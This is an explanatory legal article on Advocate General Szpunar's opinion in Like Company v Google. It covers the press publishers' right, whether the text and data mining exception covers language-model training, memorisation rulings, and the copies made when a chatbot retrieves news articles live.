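# Text and data mining, live retrieval and paywalls in the Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google

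## What is the dispute, and what was the Court asked?

*Like Company v Google Ireland* (Case C-250/25) is the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, accuses Google of infringing its rights through Gemini, a chatbot that fetches news articles from the web and uses them to answer users' questions. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges on how to decide the case (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). An Advocate General is a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges rule, and they have not yet ruled in this case.

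Two EU directives, laws that each member state must write into its own national law, govern the dispute. The InfoSoc Directive (Directive 2001/29) contains the EU's general rules on copying works and making them available online. The later CDSM Directive (Directive 2019/790 on copyright in the Digital Single Market) gave press publishers their own right over the online use of their publications. It also created an exception for text and data mining (the TDM exception), which allows copying lawfully accessible material for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out.

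### The publisher, the chatbot and the dolphins

Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which covers the area around Lake Balaton and is free to read. The company relies on advertising revenue, which rises and falls with the number of visitors, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). A reader who gets the substance of an article from a chatbot and never opens the page therefore brings the company no advertising revenue.

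Other publishers protect their articles with a paywall, which shows the full text only to people who have paid or subscribed. Like Company's case involves no paywall, so Szpunar's comments on paywalls matter mainly for publishers that use them.

The defendant, Google Ireland, belongs to the Alphabet group and offers the chatbot, first called Bard and later Gemini, to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Like Company sued it before the Budapest Környéki Törvényszék, a regional court in Hungary. The publisher alleges that Google trained its models on the portals' articles, and that Bard and then Gemini repeatedly copied those articles and made them available to the public between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. Those dates appear in the press release on the opinion, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).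 The 2025 summary gives 7 February 2024 as the end date, as does most commentary from before the opinion.

Like Company's example is an article of 21 July 2023, which reported that Kozsó, a well-known Hungarian singer, still hoped to keep freshwater dolphins in an aquarium beside the lake. He said he had wanted to do this for over two decades. A user later asked Gemini for a summary, in Hungarian, of the balatonkornyeke.hu article about Kozsó's plan to introduce dolphins into the lake. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), drawing on the text of the opinion, reports that Gemini described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, that could hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. Gemini added that critics feared the dolphins would not adapt and that the building work would harm the environment.

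The article contained none of this. The figures are also inconsistent, since a rectangular pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres. Google told the Hungarian court that most of the answer was "hallucination", the usual word for false statements that a language model produces while generating plausible text.

Accounts of the episode differ. Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a legal study with funding from Google, write that Like Company typed the prompt as a test and that the answer accurately summarised the article's key information. In Szpunar's account, as Rijo relays it, the user is unknown and several of the answer's statements have no basis in the article. Szpunar's version probably deserves more trust, since he had the case file and the hearing to work from. TechnoLlama's *First case on AI and copyright referred to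 the CJEU* pointed out that the Hungarian court did not reproduce the answer in the reference, so early commentators could hardly check it.

TechnoLlama also doubted, from a look through the site, that its articles were original, because they carried no author's name and looked like short summaries of other organisations' reporting. Bonadio and colleagues found the opposite for the dolphin article, a 579-word piece with details that other outlets had not widely reported. Originality matters less here than it could in an ordinary copyright case, because Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles. It relies only on the press publishers' right, whose purpose is to protect a publisher's investment.

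More awkwardly for the publisher, it alleges continuous infringement over almost a year but has put forward only one answer from the chatbot. Its lawyer, Gyula Rátz, told the judges that the dolphin example was only one illustration of a broader problem, according to Courthouse News' *News publisher rails against lack of compensation for Google AI overviews*. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, called the reference "factually murky" and urged the Court to be cautious with it.

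### Training and retrieval

Gemini could have obtained the contents of a news article in two ways, and much of the legal argument depends on which one it used.

The chatbot runs on large language models. These are neural networks, in practice very large arrays of numbers (their parameters). Given some text, a model predicts the next word or part of a word. The software adds this prediction to the text and repeats the process to build whole sentences.

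Training sets the model's parameters before anyone uses it. Bonadio and colleagues describe the stages. Developers gather a huge collection of texts, remove duplicates and damaged files, and split the rest into small units called tokens. The training software turns the tokens into numbers and gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce prediction errors. Temporary copies of the texts are made during this process. Afterwards the model holds no archive a user could browse, although it can memorise some passages, mostly those repeated often in the training data. It also has a cut-off date, since nothing published after the developers gathered their texts can have affected its parameters.

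Retrieval, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) or grounding, begins only when a user asks something. The system searches the web or a search index for relevant pages, selects the most relevant passages, and places their text next to the user's question in the model's context window, which holds the text the model can use in that conversation. The model then generates an answer from the question and the passages, and its parameters do not change. This lets a chatbot discuss news published after its model was trained.

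The evidence strongly suggests that the chatbot retrieved the dolphin article. Bonadio and colleagues identify the model as Gemini 1.0 and give its training cut-off as February 2023, five months before the article appeared. The Wolters Kluwer blog post *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had already reached the same conclusion from the reference alone. The user named the website and described the article closely enough for a search to find it, and Google had told the Hungarian court that the chatbot collects data through Google Search. The post compares the process with Google Translate, which also takes the live text of a page, passes it through an AI model and returns a transformed version.

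The Hungarian court did not distinguish between the two processes. It described Gemini as neither a database nor an information retrieval system, but a few lines later wrote that the chatbot uses the Google Search database to collect data. Both statements can be true if the first concerns the model and the second the search engine attached to it, but the court did not say so. The confusion lasted into the hearing. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* (2026) complained that the Advocate General at one point used "training", "grounding" and "RAG" interchangeably. In his written opinion, Szpunar deals with training and retrieval in separate parts.

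### The press publishers' right

Like Company relies on the right in Article 15 of the CDSM Directive. The EU legislature introduced this right because the press was losing income online. In an earlier case on the same article, Advocate General Szpunar wrote that new reading habits, online press reviews and competition from other digital channels had together caused "a drastic reduction in the revenues of publishers" (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-797/23*, 2025).

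Press publishers with their seat in an EU member state hold the right against "information society service providers", roughly anyone who runs an online service commercially. The right covers only online use, so a publisher cannot invoke it against printed books or photocopying. The directive defines a press publication as a collection, made up mainly of journalistic writing, that is an individual item within a newspaper, magazine or other regularly updated publication under a single title. The collection must aim to inform the general public about news or other topics, and a service provider must publish it on its own initiative and under its own editorial responsibility and control. Scientific and academic journals are excluded.

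Article 15 does not spell out what a publisher may forbid. It borrows two rights from the InfoSoc Directive.

The reproduction right, in Article 2 of that directive, is the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit copying. It covers copies that are "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent", by any means and in any form, in whole or in part. A copy held momentarily in a computer's memory can therefore count as a reproduction even if nobody ever sees it, so the technical details of retrieval matter in law.

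Article 3(2) contains the right of making available to the public, which covers material that members of the public can access from a place and at a time they choose. Putting an article on an open website is the standard example. Like Company says that a chatbot also makes an article available to the public when it displays the article's content in a conversation.

The press publishers' right has limits that copyright lacks:

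- Individual users may make private or non-commercial use of press publications.
- Hyperlinks are free.
- So is the use of "individual words or very short extracts".
- The right expires two years after publication, counted from 1 January of the following year.

By that count, the dolphin article's protection ran until the end of 2025. All the conduct in the lawsuit falls within that term, but a chatbot that summarised the article today would not infringe the publisher's right. Authors' copyright lasts for seventy years after the author's death. Article 15 leaves journalists' own rights intact and entitles them to an appropriate share of what publishers earn from online services under the publishers' right.

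The directive sets no word limit for a "very short extract", and the parties disagree about what the phrase means. Like Company argues that a service may use at most the title without the publisher's consent. It also objects to measuring an extract as a proportion of the article, because a service could then take a great deal from a long piece. Google argues that Gemini's answers stay within the limit and that, in any case, most of the answer about the dolphins did not come from the publisher.

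The exclusion for private use also raises the question of who, in law, makes the copy. If it is the person who asks a chatbot about an article for their own interest, that person is an individual user and the publisher may have no claim. The exclusion does not help Google if Google makes the copy, because Google is a commercial service.

### The four questions

The Hungarian court suspended its proceedings and put four questions to the Court of Justice. Like Company had asked it to do so, on the ground that both sides needed to know how EU law applies to the new technology before they could argue their case properly. In outline, the questions are these:

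1. Does a chatbot communicate a press publication to the public when its answer displays text that partly matches a publisher's web page and is long enough for Article 15 to protect it? If so, does it matter that the chatbot merely predicts the next word from patterns?
2. Does the training of a language model involve reproduction?
3. If it does, does the TDM exception cover that reproduction where the works were lawfully accessible?
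4. Suppose a user gives the chatbot an instruction that matches or refers to the text of a press publication, and the answer displays all or part of it. Does the provider of the chatbot thereby reproduce the publication?

Questions 2 and 3 are about training. Only questions 1 and 4, which are about the chatbot's answers, fit what happened to the dolphin article. None of the four mentions retrieval by name, although the example depends on it.

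The Hungarian court wanted to know whether the CDSM Directive covers chatbots of this kind, since the EU adopted it in April 2019, before they were on the market. It also asked how Article 15 relates to Article 3(2) of the InfoSoc Directive, and whether that older provision might exclude Article 15.

According to the summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, Google raised several defences before the Hungarian court. It argued that Hungarian law does not apply to the training, which took place outside Hungary. It also argued that the answers are neither reproductions nor acts of making available, and that they reach no "new public" (in the Court's case law, an audience beyond the one the rightholder had in mind) because every internet user could already read the articles. If there was any copying, Google said, the TDM exception or the older exception for temporary copies permits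 it. Anticipating an argument about consent, Like Company said that its consent to appear in search results did not extend to a chatbot's use of the articles beyond what the law allows.

### From the reference to the opinion

On 10 March 2025, the Hungarian court decided to refer the case, and the Court received the request on 3 April. The hearing took place on 10 March 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Fifteen judges sat as the Grand Chamber, which the Court reserves for important cases, and its President, Koen Lenaerts, presided.

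Courthouse News reported that much of the hearing dealt with how language models work. Octavia Spineanu-Matei, the judge responsible for preparing the case, asked whether Google accepted that a model might memorise existing text. Google's lawyer Albrecht Conrad conceded that nobody can rule this out statistically, but said there was no evidence that Gemini had reproduced a specific article. The European Commission asked the judges to treat the training of a model separately from what it later produces. It argued that detecting patterns across large amounts of data is not in itself reproduction, though the assessment depends on how a given system operates.

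Szpunar was due to deliver his opinion on 3 September 2026 but delivered it two months later. It has 240 numbered points and 243 footnotes. He says it is unusually long because he discusses part of the reference that he regards as hypothetical, to assist the Court. On that part, he sometimes gives only a provisional view and reserves the right to refine it in later cases.

Even his firm conclusions are not binding. An Advocate General works independently of the judges, who may follow the proposed solution in whole or in part, or reject it. Szpunar's views on this subject do carry some weight, because the Grand Chamber largely reached the same result as he had in the earlier case on Article 15, which Meta brought over Italy's rules on fair compensation for publishers. That case did not involve chatbots, however, and it is a weak basis for predicting this one. The judges have begun deliberating.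 Their judgment will bind the Hungarian court and any other national court that faces a similar problem. The Hungarian court will then apply it to the facts and decide who wins.

According to the press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union, Advocate General Szpunar advises the Court to declare the questions on training inadmissible. For completeness, he adds that the text and data mining exception, as a rule, permits the use of protected works to train a language model.

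Advocate General Szpunar proposes that a chatbot's live retrieval and reuse of a press publication can infringe the publisher's right in two circumstances. The first is unlawful access, in particular where the chatbot bypasses an effective technical measure, such as a paywall, that restricts access to the page or its automated copying. The second is an answer that goes beyond the facts and reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Szpunar doubts that the dolphin summary meets this test. Answers that systematically reuse expression in this way will generally also infringe the right of making available. The provider is responsible where such use is inherent in its business model, or where it has failed to take credible and effective measures against it.

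## What does the text and data mining exception allow, and does it cover training?

Copying a protected text in the EU generally requires the rightholder's permission, and developers copy millions of texts to train a language model. Most of these texts come from the open web, where asking every rightholder would not be feasible, so developers rely on the text and data mining (TDM) exception in Article 4 of the CDSM Directive. The directive was adopted more than three years before ChatGPT was released, and lawyers still disagree about whether an exception written for data analysis covers training models that generate text.

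### The terms of Article 4

Article 2(2) of the directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, which includes, but is not limited to, patterns, trends and correlations. Under this definition, a pharmaceutical company is mining text when it runs software over thousands of journal articles to find reports of a side effect, and so is a bank when it uses software to measure the mood of the financial press.

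Article 4 allows reproduction (copying) and extraction for text and data mining. Extraction is a term from EU database law for transferring all or a substantial part of a database to another medium. The exception limits authors' right of reproduction, the corresponding rights in databases and software, and the copying part of the press publishers' right. It does not limit the right of making available to the public. A developer may therefore assemble a private collection of news articles and analyse it, but Article 4 does not allow it to put the collection online or show the articles to a chatbot's users.

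The developer must have lawful access to the material. According to the directive's preamble, this includes access to works that a rightholder has put online for the public, so Like Company's free portals seem to meet the condition. That reasoning does not extend to material that a developer reaches by getting past a paywall.

A developer may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires. The directive does not specify when mining ends, which leaves AI companies in some doubt about how long they may keep a collection, since they often use the same one to train successive models.

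A rightholder can also opt out by expressly reserving the use of its material, for instance by machine-readable means if the material is on the public web. Otherwise, anyone with lawful access may copy the material for mining without permission or payment.

Article 3 of the directive contains a separate exception for scientific research. Only research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, can use it. They too need lawful access, but rightholders cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids the mining is unenforceable. The directive does not make such terms unenforceable for mining under Article 4. Researchers may also keep their copies to verify results if they store them securely.

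A research institute does not qualify under Article 3 if a company has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. This should stop an AI developer from setting up its own institute to escape opt-outs. What counts as research is less certain. EU law has given scientific research special treatment since the Rental and Lending Directive of 1992, but Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* points out that the legislation offers little formal definition of it. The Hungarian court asked only about Article 4, the exception open to commercial companies.

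### Why Szpunar would leave the training questions unanswered

Szpunar considers both questions on training hypothetical. The Court of Justice interprets EU law so that national courts can decide real disputes. It normally presumes that their questions are relevant, but under its settled case law it refuses to answer hypothetical ones.

The Advocate General finds nothing to support the assumption that Google used Like Company's articles to train Gemini's models. The dolphin article does not support this assumption, because it appeared months after the reported cut-off date of the training data. Google could have used older articles from the same portals, but the case contains no evidence that it did.

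This is a difficulty for publishers in general, since only the developer knows exactly what it used. The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, as the law firm Hannes Snellman notes. But a small local news site may still be unable to tell from a summary whether its articles were used.

The questions would have failed even with better evidence, because Szpunar also concludes that training a language model is not an "online use" of a press publication. Article 15 gives publishers control over online use only. On his reading, a publisher could not invoke this right against training even if it proved that a developer had copied its entire archive. He does, however, regard live retrieval as an online use.

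Authors' copyright has no such restriction. A newspaper that has acquired the copyright in its journalists' articles could still object to their use in training, and the developer would then need Article 4 or another exception. Like Company disclaimed copyright at the hearing, so it cannot make that objection.

Article 4 expressly lists the press publishers' right among the rights it limits, which seems to conflict with Szpunar's reading. Listing that right would be pointless if mining could never be an online use. But the two provisions are consistent if some mining takes place within an online service and model training does not.

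If the judges follow this advice, they will leave the question of training for another case. Some scholars would welcome that. Péter Mezei, Martin Kretschmer, Thomas Margoni and Alexander Peukert drafted the European Copyright Society's comment, which urged the Court to be cautious. They accepted that the publisher had a plausible complaint about the chatbot's answers but warned that such a problematic reference could have far-reaching consequences. The society says that no stakeholder funds or instructs it, whereas many participants in the debate have money at stake.

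Szpunar nevertheless addresses the training questions, in places only provisionally. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he concludes that the TDM exception permits training as a rule.

### Training outside the EU

Szpunar first considers the old problem of whether EU law can protect rightholders against training outside the EU. The Court's press release does not include his answer.

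Copyright is territorial, so American law governs copying on a server in Oregon, even if the author is French and the work was published only on French websites. Google raised this point in Hungary when it argued that Hungarian law did not apply to the training of its models. If that argument is right, Article 4 has little to do with a model trained entirely in the United States, because there is no infringement under EU law for the exception to excuse.

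The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs under Article 4. According to its preamble, this duty applies to every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. But it is a regulatory duty, and it does not clearly give an individual author or publisher the right to sue over copying in another country.

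A Munich court considered training in the United States in *GEMA v Suno*, a case about a music generator. GEMA is the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. According to Conventus Law, the court took jurisdiction over copying in the United States under a special rule for collecting societies. It then applied American copyright law and rejected the defence of fair use, the flexible American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. Because the court applied American law, its ruling against the developer on this point does not help interpret Article 4.

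The court also held that Suno's model had memorised musical works and that this amounted to reproduction in Germany. This finding could matter more in the long run. If a finished model can contain copies, a developer that brings the model to Europe may bring the copies with it, and having trained the model elsewhere would be a much weaker defence.

### Copies made before and during training

Szpunar examines both the stages before training and the training itself, and concludes that reproduction takes place.

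A developer usually copies the material into a dataset, converts it into a usable format and processes it during training and testing (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The reproduction right covers the copies made in these steps, whether they remain on a disk for years or disappear from memory almost at once.

The Court's earlier case law also supports this. In *Infopaq* (2009), a Danish media-monitoring company scanned newspaper articles, converted them into searchable text and printed each keyword with the five words on either side of it. The Court held that storing and printing an eleven-word extract could be a partial reproduction if those words expressed the author's own intellectual creation. Training normally involves copying much more than that, because the datasets contain whole articles.

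Bonadio and colleagues, whose study Google funded, argue that training is not in itself reproduction. The European Commission took a similar position on pattern detection at the hearing. Andres Guadamuz, a co-author of the study, also writes the TechnoLlama blog, so the study and the blog should not count as independent support for the same position.

This argument is stronger for some stages than for others. Software that adjusts a model's parameters calculates statistical relations between tokens, which need not involve copying the text, just as counting the words in a novel does not reproduce the novel. But the software needs a copy to calculate from. Bonadio and colleagues themselves describe temporary copies, and it is hard to see how a downloaded article in a dataset could be anything but a copy.

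A developer that copies nothing needs no exception, so it would not have to respect opt-outs or meet the rule on lawful access. In Szpunar's view, developers may copy texts for training, but only on the conditions in Article 4. This is less favourable to them than the headline "training is permitted" implies.

Google's spokesperson told AFP that the Advocate General recognises that EU law allows the training of AI models on publicly accessible information (AFP, *IA*, 2026). The company also mentioned that publishers can object to the use of their content. Public accessibility alone is not enough, though, because a page that everyone can read may still carry a valid opt-out.

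### Does the trained model contain copies?

Szpunar deals with the trained model separately from the copying done to train it. A developer could delete its dataset after training and still face a claim if the model retained some of the texts. The press release does not report his view on this point either, and the most important European ruling on it comes from a national court.

A regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI on 11 November 2025 over its language models' use of lyrics by nine German authors, according to Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026). GEMA, which brought the claim, argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and reproduced them without permission. Simple requests for a song's words had produced text very close to the original, and the court thought the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence.

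The Munich court concluded that the models' parameters contained the lyrics, even though the lyrics cannot be read directly in a model's file. The reproduction right covers copies in any form, and the court considered it enough that the model had fixed the text in numerical values and that a user could make it visible again with a prompt.

OpenAI could not rely on the TDM exception for these copies. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), by a European think tank that works on open access to digital resources, points out that the court accepted that the exception applies to the development of AI models but not to the memorisation of training data. This reading is better than that of some commentators, who had presented the judgment as proof that the exception does not allow AI training at all. A court that rejected the exception for all training would have had no reason to single out memorisation.

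The distinction follows from the purpose of Article 4, which is to permit copying for analysis. Creating a dataset serves that purpose, but storing a song in a model well enough for the model to reproduce it goes beyond what the analysis requires.

Developers cannot know in advance exactly which passages a model will memorise, so the legality of part of a training run may depend on its result. They can reduce the risk by removing duplicates from the data, and can block some memorised passages from appearing in answers. But blocking an answer does not remove the copy from the parameters, and on the Munich court's reasoning that copy is itself an infringement.

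The High Court in London reached a different result a week before the Munich ruling. It held at first instance that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law, because the model did not store the photographs used in its training. The claimant had not shown that the model contained its pictures, whereas GEMA could point to recognisable lyrics.

The Munich judgment was not final when the court delivered it, and it does not bind the Court of Justice. Its relevance to Like Company is also limited. The lyrics of well-known songs appear on many websites, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. A short report that appeared once on a regional news portal is much less likely to be memorised. Anyone applying the ruling to the press would first need evidence that a model could reproduce particular articles without fetching them from the web.

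### Does "mining" include training?

The Court of Justice normally interprets a provision by its wording, its context and its purpose. Szpunar applies this method to Article 4 and concludes that the exception generally covers copying to train language models.

The definition's wording gives developers a good deal of support. It includes "any" automated analytical technique and lists correlations as one kind of information that mining can generate, and training is an automated process that finds correlations between tokens.

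The main textual difficulty is whether training generates "information", as the definition of text and data mining requires. A bank that mines newspapers learns something about them, such as how many articles contain forecasts of a recession. A language model's parameters also result from analysing texts, but hardly anyone reads them to learn about those texts. They are valuable because the model uses them to produce new sentences, some of which may compete with the originals. One can therefore doubt whether they are information in the ordinary sense. However, the definition does not exclude results that only a machine can use, and Article 4 does not limit what a company may do with the results of its mining.

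The AI Act strengthens the case for including training. It requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the CDSM Directive. This requirement would be strange if Article 4 never applied to training, because rightholders would have no exception to opt out of. However, the AI Act was adopted in 2024 and does not amend the 2019 Directive, so while it is good evidence of what the legislature believed in 2024, it is weaker evidence of what the Directive means.

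The directive's preamble says that public and private bodies use text and data mining in many areas, including "the development of new applications or technologies". Article 4 was meant to give them more legal certainty. A language model easily counts as a new application or technology, even if most legislators in 2019 were thinking of something else.

Critics reply that the legislature never weighed the interests now at stake. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, an early text generator, only two months before the directive's adoption, and no public chatbot could yet replace a visit to a news site. The European Copyright Society (2025) took a middle position in an opinion that predates the Hungarian reference. It acknowledged that AI's development could not have been fully anticipated, but thought the exception could cover some of the operations involved in training. It firmly rejected the idea that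 the exception covers every stage, from curating a dataset to generating text for a user, and called for a separate assessment of who copies what at each stage.

Szpunar is more favourable to developers than the society was, because he regards training as generally permitted. But, much as the society asked, he examines the dataset, the training, the finished model and the answers separately, so permission to copy at one stage does not determine whether the next is legal.

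The Budapest Court of Appeal has also treated large-scale web scraping and indexing as text and data mining under Article 4, according to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*. Scraping means copying web pages automatically, and indexing means organising them so that software can search them. Both can be steps towards a training dataset, but search engines also scrape and index pages without training a language model.

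Bitkom (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, claims "broad agreement" that the exception applies to AI training. It relies on *Kneschke v LAION*, a Hamburg case in which a photographer sued a non-profit over its dataset for image generators. The non-profit had downloaded his photograph to check whether it matched its written description. The regional court ruled for the non-profit in 2024, mainly under the German version of the research exception in Article 3. The appeal court upheld the result in December 2025 and also applied the German version of Article 4.

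This supports Bitkom's view of dataset preparation, but neither court had to decide whether the exception covers the later training of a generative model. "Broad agreement" is also an overstatement. Some scholars reject this use of the exception, mainly because of the three-step test, and Bitkom represents technology companies, so it has an interest in treating the question as settled.

### Pirate sites and shadow libraries

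Even on a broad reading, Article 4 does not permit training on everything a crawler can reach. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar would exclude obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (websites that offer huge collections of books and academic papers without permission). He would also forbid developers from circumventing technical protection measures to obtain training data. KIberblick, a German trade site, discloses that it used AI assistance to produce the article, so the exact wording of these limits should be taken from the opinion itself.

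The exclusion of pirate sources is consistent with existing law. In *ACI Adam* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the private copying exception does not cover copies from an unlawful source, although the text of that exception contains no condition about sources. The wording of Article 4 is stricter, since it limits the exception to lawfully accessible material.

In June 2025, the American judge William Alsup drew a comparable distinction. He held that Anthropic's training of its models on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse the company for building a permanent library of pirated copies.

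A developer can keep a well-known shadow library out of its crawl, but it cannot easily check whether an ordinary blog has copied a newspaper article without permission. A crawl of billions of pages will include many such copies. A limit that covers only obviously illegal sources would probably spare the developer from investigating each page, but it would leave the newspaper whose article was copied somewhat worse off.

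### The three-step test

Article 4 must also pass the general three-step test for copyright exceptions. Under this test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. The test comes from international copyright treaties. Article 5(5) of the InfoSoc Directive repeats it, and the CDSM Directive applies it to text and data mining.

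Szpunar finds that all the test's conditions are met and concludes that it does not require a narrower reading of Article 4. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a doctrinal analysis of the same referral, argues instead that applying the mining exception to generative uses is incompatible with the test.

The best-known interpretation of the requirement that an exception be limited to a special case comes from a World Trade Organization panel. In 2000, it examined American rules that let bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. The panel said that an exception must be clearly defined and narrow in scope, and it rejected the main exemption partly because most American bars and restaurants qualified for it. The ruling does not bind the Court of Justice on this question.

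Training is hard to describe as narrow given the amount of material involved, since a developer may copy a large part of the public web, affecting nearly every author who publishes there. It looks more limited in terms of the acts permitted, because Article 4 allows copying for only one kind of purpose, requires lawful access, and excludes material whose rightholder has opted out. Szpunar accepts that this is a special case, and the article's express conditions make that reasonable, though hardly inevitable.

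An exception conflicts with normal exploitation when the free use competes with the ways rightholders usually earn money from their works. A newspaper earns money from readers and advertisers, and some publishers now also sell licences to AI companies.

*Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* focuses on the first kind of income. It argues that AI answers can become functional substitutes for original works and so affect their normal exploitation. A reader who is satisfied with a chatbot's version of the news may never open the newspaper's page. The paper argues that courts should consider this substitution when deciding whether an exception applies, though it does not treat it as a formal test of infringement.

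The disagreement is largely about whether courts should attribute the effects of a chatbot's answers to the copying done during training. Newspapers lose readers to the answers, not to the training dataset, and EU law has separate rules for answers that reproduce protected expression. The case for forbidding the earlier copying is weaker if those rules work, and stronger if they don't cover many harmful substitutes, for example because the answers repeat only facts. Szpunar finds no conflict with normal exploitation.

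Publishers can point to existing licensing agreements as proof that selling access for training has become a normal way of exploiting their archives. Developers can reply that the existence of a licensing market is weak evidence that the law requires permission. Article 4 partly avoids this circular argument by letting a publisher opt out and then offer a licence.

The **unreasonable prejudice** requirement concerns only excessive losses, because almost every exception causes rightholders some loss. The WTO panel described excessive losses as an unreasonable loss of income. Compensation can sometimes make a loss acceptable, but Article 4 provides for none.

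Bitkom opposes a German plan to pay authors whose works were "necessary" for the development of generative AI. It argues that no single work in a snapshot of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, was necessary, and that only the collection as a whole was. This is probably correct about any single article, because a model trained without it would perform almost identically. It is less persuasive as an argument about fairness, because the same reasoning applies to every work in the collection. Nobody would be paid, even though the developer would have no model without the collection.

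Szpunar finds no unreasonable prejudice. The right to opt out is important support for that conclusion, because a publisher that objects to training can withdraw its material in advance. But the right protects only publishers that know about it and can express their refusal in a form that crawlers recognise. It also does little for a publisher that opted out after a developer had copied its articles, since the developer cannot simply remove one newspaper from a trained model.

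## Which copies does live retrieval make, and does any exception cover them?

A chatbot that answers from live web pages copies articles after its training has ended, and it may copy the same article several times before the user sees any of the answer. Most of these are technical copies, which stay inside the system.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a news site near Lake Balaton reports that a car ferry will stop running for repairs until 14 April. Most of the 500-word article is about the ferry company's finances. The site has no paywall and does not block bots, and its publisher has not opted out of text and data mining. A reader asks a chatbot when the ferry will run again.

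The system first turns the question into a search query, such as "Balaton ferry repairs reopening". It sends the query to a search index and receives a list of pages ranked by relevance. Neither step copies the article, but the index usually holds a copy already, because a search engine can find a page only after its crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, has collected the text.

The system then gets the text either by fetching the page from the publisher's server, much as a browser would, or by reading the stored text from the index. Only the live fetch appears in the publisher's server records, so a publisher may not know how often a chatbot uses its articles.

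Next, the software removes menus and advertisements and splits a long text into passages. It commonly converts the question and each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and compares the lists to find the passages closest to the question. A short news report often needs no selection. Gemini 1.0's context window of about 32,000 tokens could hold many such reports at once.

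The software places the chosen text in the context window with the question, and the model generates its answer one token at a time. Meanwhile, the machines running the model hold the article's text in memory, along with intermediate results calculated from it. In the ferry example, the answer might be a single sentence with the date and a link.

The system can delete its working copies as soon as the answer is complete, but it often keeps some of them. It may cache the page to avoid fetching it again for the next person who asks, or keep the passages in the conversation for follow-up questions. Engineers may also log the passages to investigate faults.

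| Stage | Copy of the article | Typical duration | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the search index | Usually the full text | Days to months | Search engine |
| Searching | None | – | – |
| Fetching the page | Full page | Seconds, or longer in a cache | Chatbot provider |
| Splitting and ranking | Passages and their embeddings | Seconds, or as long as the index keeps them | Chatbot provider or search engine |
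| Generating the answer | Selected passages, often the whole of a short article | Seconds, or the length of the conversation | Chatbot provider |
| Showing the answer | Anything from a bare fact to the article's own wording | As long as the user or provider keeps the conversation | Disputed |

The last column is simpler for Google than for a company that rents access to someone else's search engine, because Google runs both the index and the chatbot. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), the competition scholar Schrepel cites point 227 of the opinion, where Szpunar notes that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot. A copy that a publisher welcomes because it brings readers from search can therefore also be used for a chatbot answer that makes the visit unnecessary.

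### Why retrieval is an online use

Szpunar finds the two questions about the chatbot's output admissible and advises the Court to answer them. According to the headings of his opinion, his reasons are that the chatbot has presumably used Like Company's articles in its answers, that retrieval is an online use of a press publication, and that EU law may regulate this use consistently with the principle of territoriality. He also concludes that the use is not "manifestly free" under Article 15(1), so it could still prove free on closer examination.

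Classifying retrieval as an online use brings it within the press publishers' right, but KIberblick explains that this alone does not make the use an infringement.

The contrast with training is easy to defend. A developer trains a model in private, often on a dataset assembled months earlier, and the finished model can run without a connection to the publisher's site. A retrieval system obtains a particular article because a user has asked about it, then delivers the result to that user through an online service. A chatbot that answers questions about the news does a similar job to news aggregators and media monitoring services, which the directive's preamble describes as new online services that earn revenue from reusing press publications.

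But developers also download much of their training data from the internet, so much training would count as online use if the term covered any use of an article obtained that way. The distinction works better if "online" describes the service in which the provider uses the article, not how the text reached its servers.

Google could still object that the publisher had put the article online for everyone, but an opinion Szpunar gave on 19 November 2026 suggests that he would not treat an article as outside the publishers' right merely because anyone can open it. Technology and entertainment companies had brought that case against a Belgian law on payments to publishers and artists. According to the CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he considers that the right does not apply when publishers themselves make their publications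 available on an online service. However, he regards a service provider's reuse of a publication that the publisher has already put online as an autonomous act within the exclusive right. That opinion does not bind the Court either, and it did not concern chatbots.

### Where does retrieval take place?

A Hungarian publisher can complain in Hungary about an answer displayed in Budapest, even though the computers that fetched the page and ran the model may have been in another country, perhaps outside the EU. Szpunar concludes that Article 15(1) can govern the chatbot's use of the articles without breaching territoriality.

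Case law supports that conclusion most strongly for Gemini's answer. In *Football Dataco v Sportradar* (2012), a company sent football data from a web server in one member state to users in another. The Court of Justice held that the sending took place at least in the users' country if the company intended to target the public there. Google offers Gemini to users in the European Economic Area, and the dolphin prompt asked for a summary in Hungarian, so a court could apply similar reasoning to the display of an answer.

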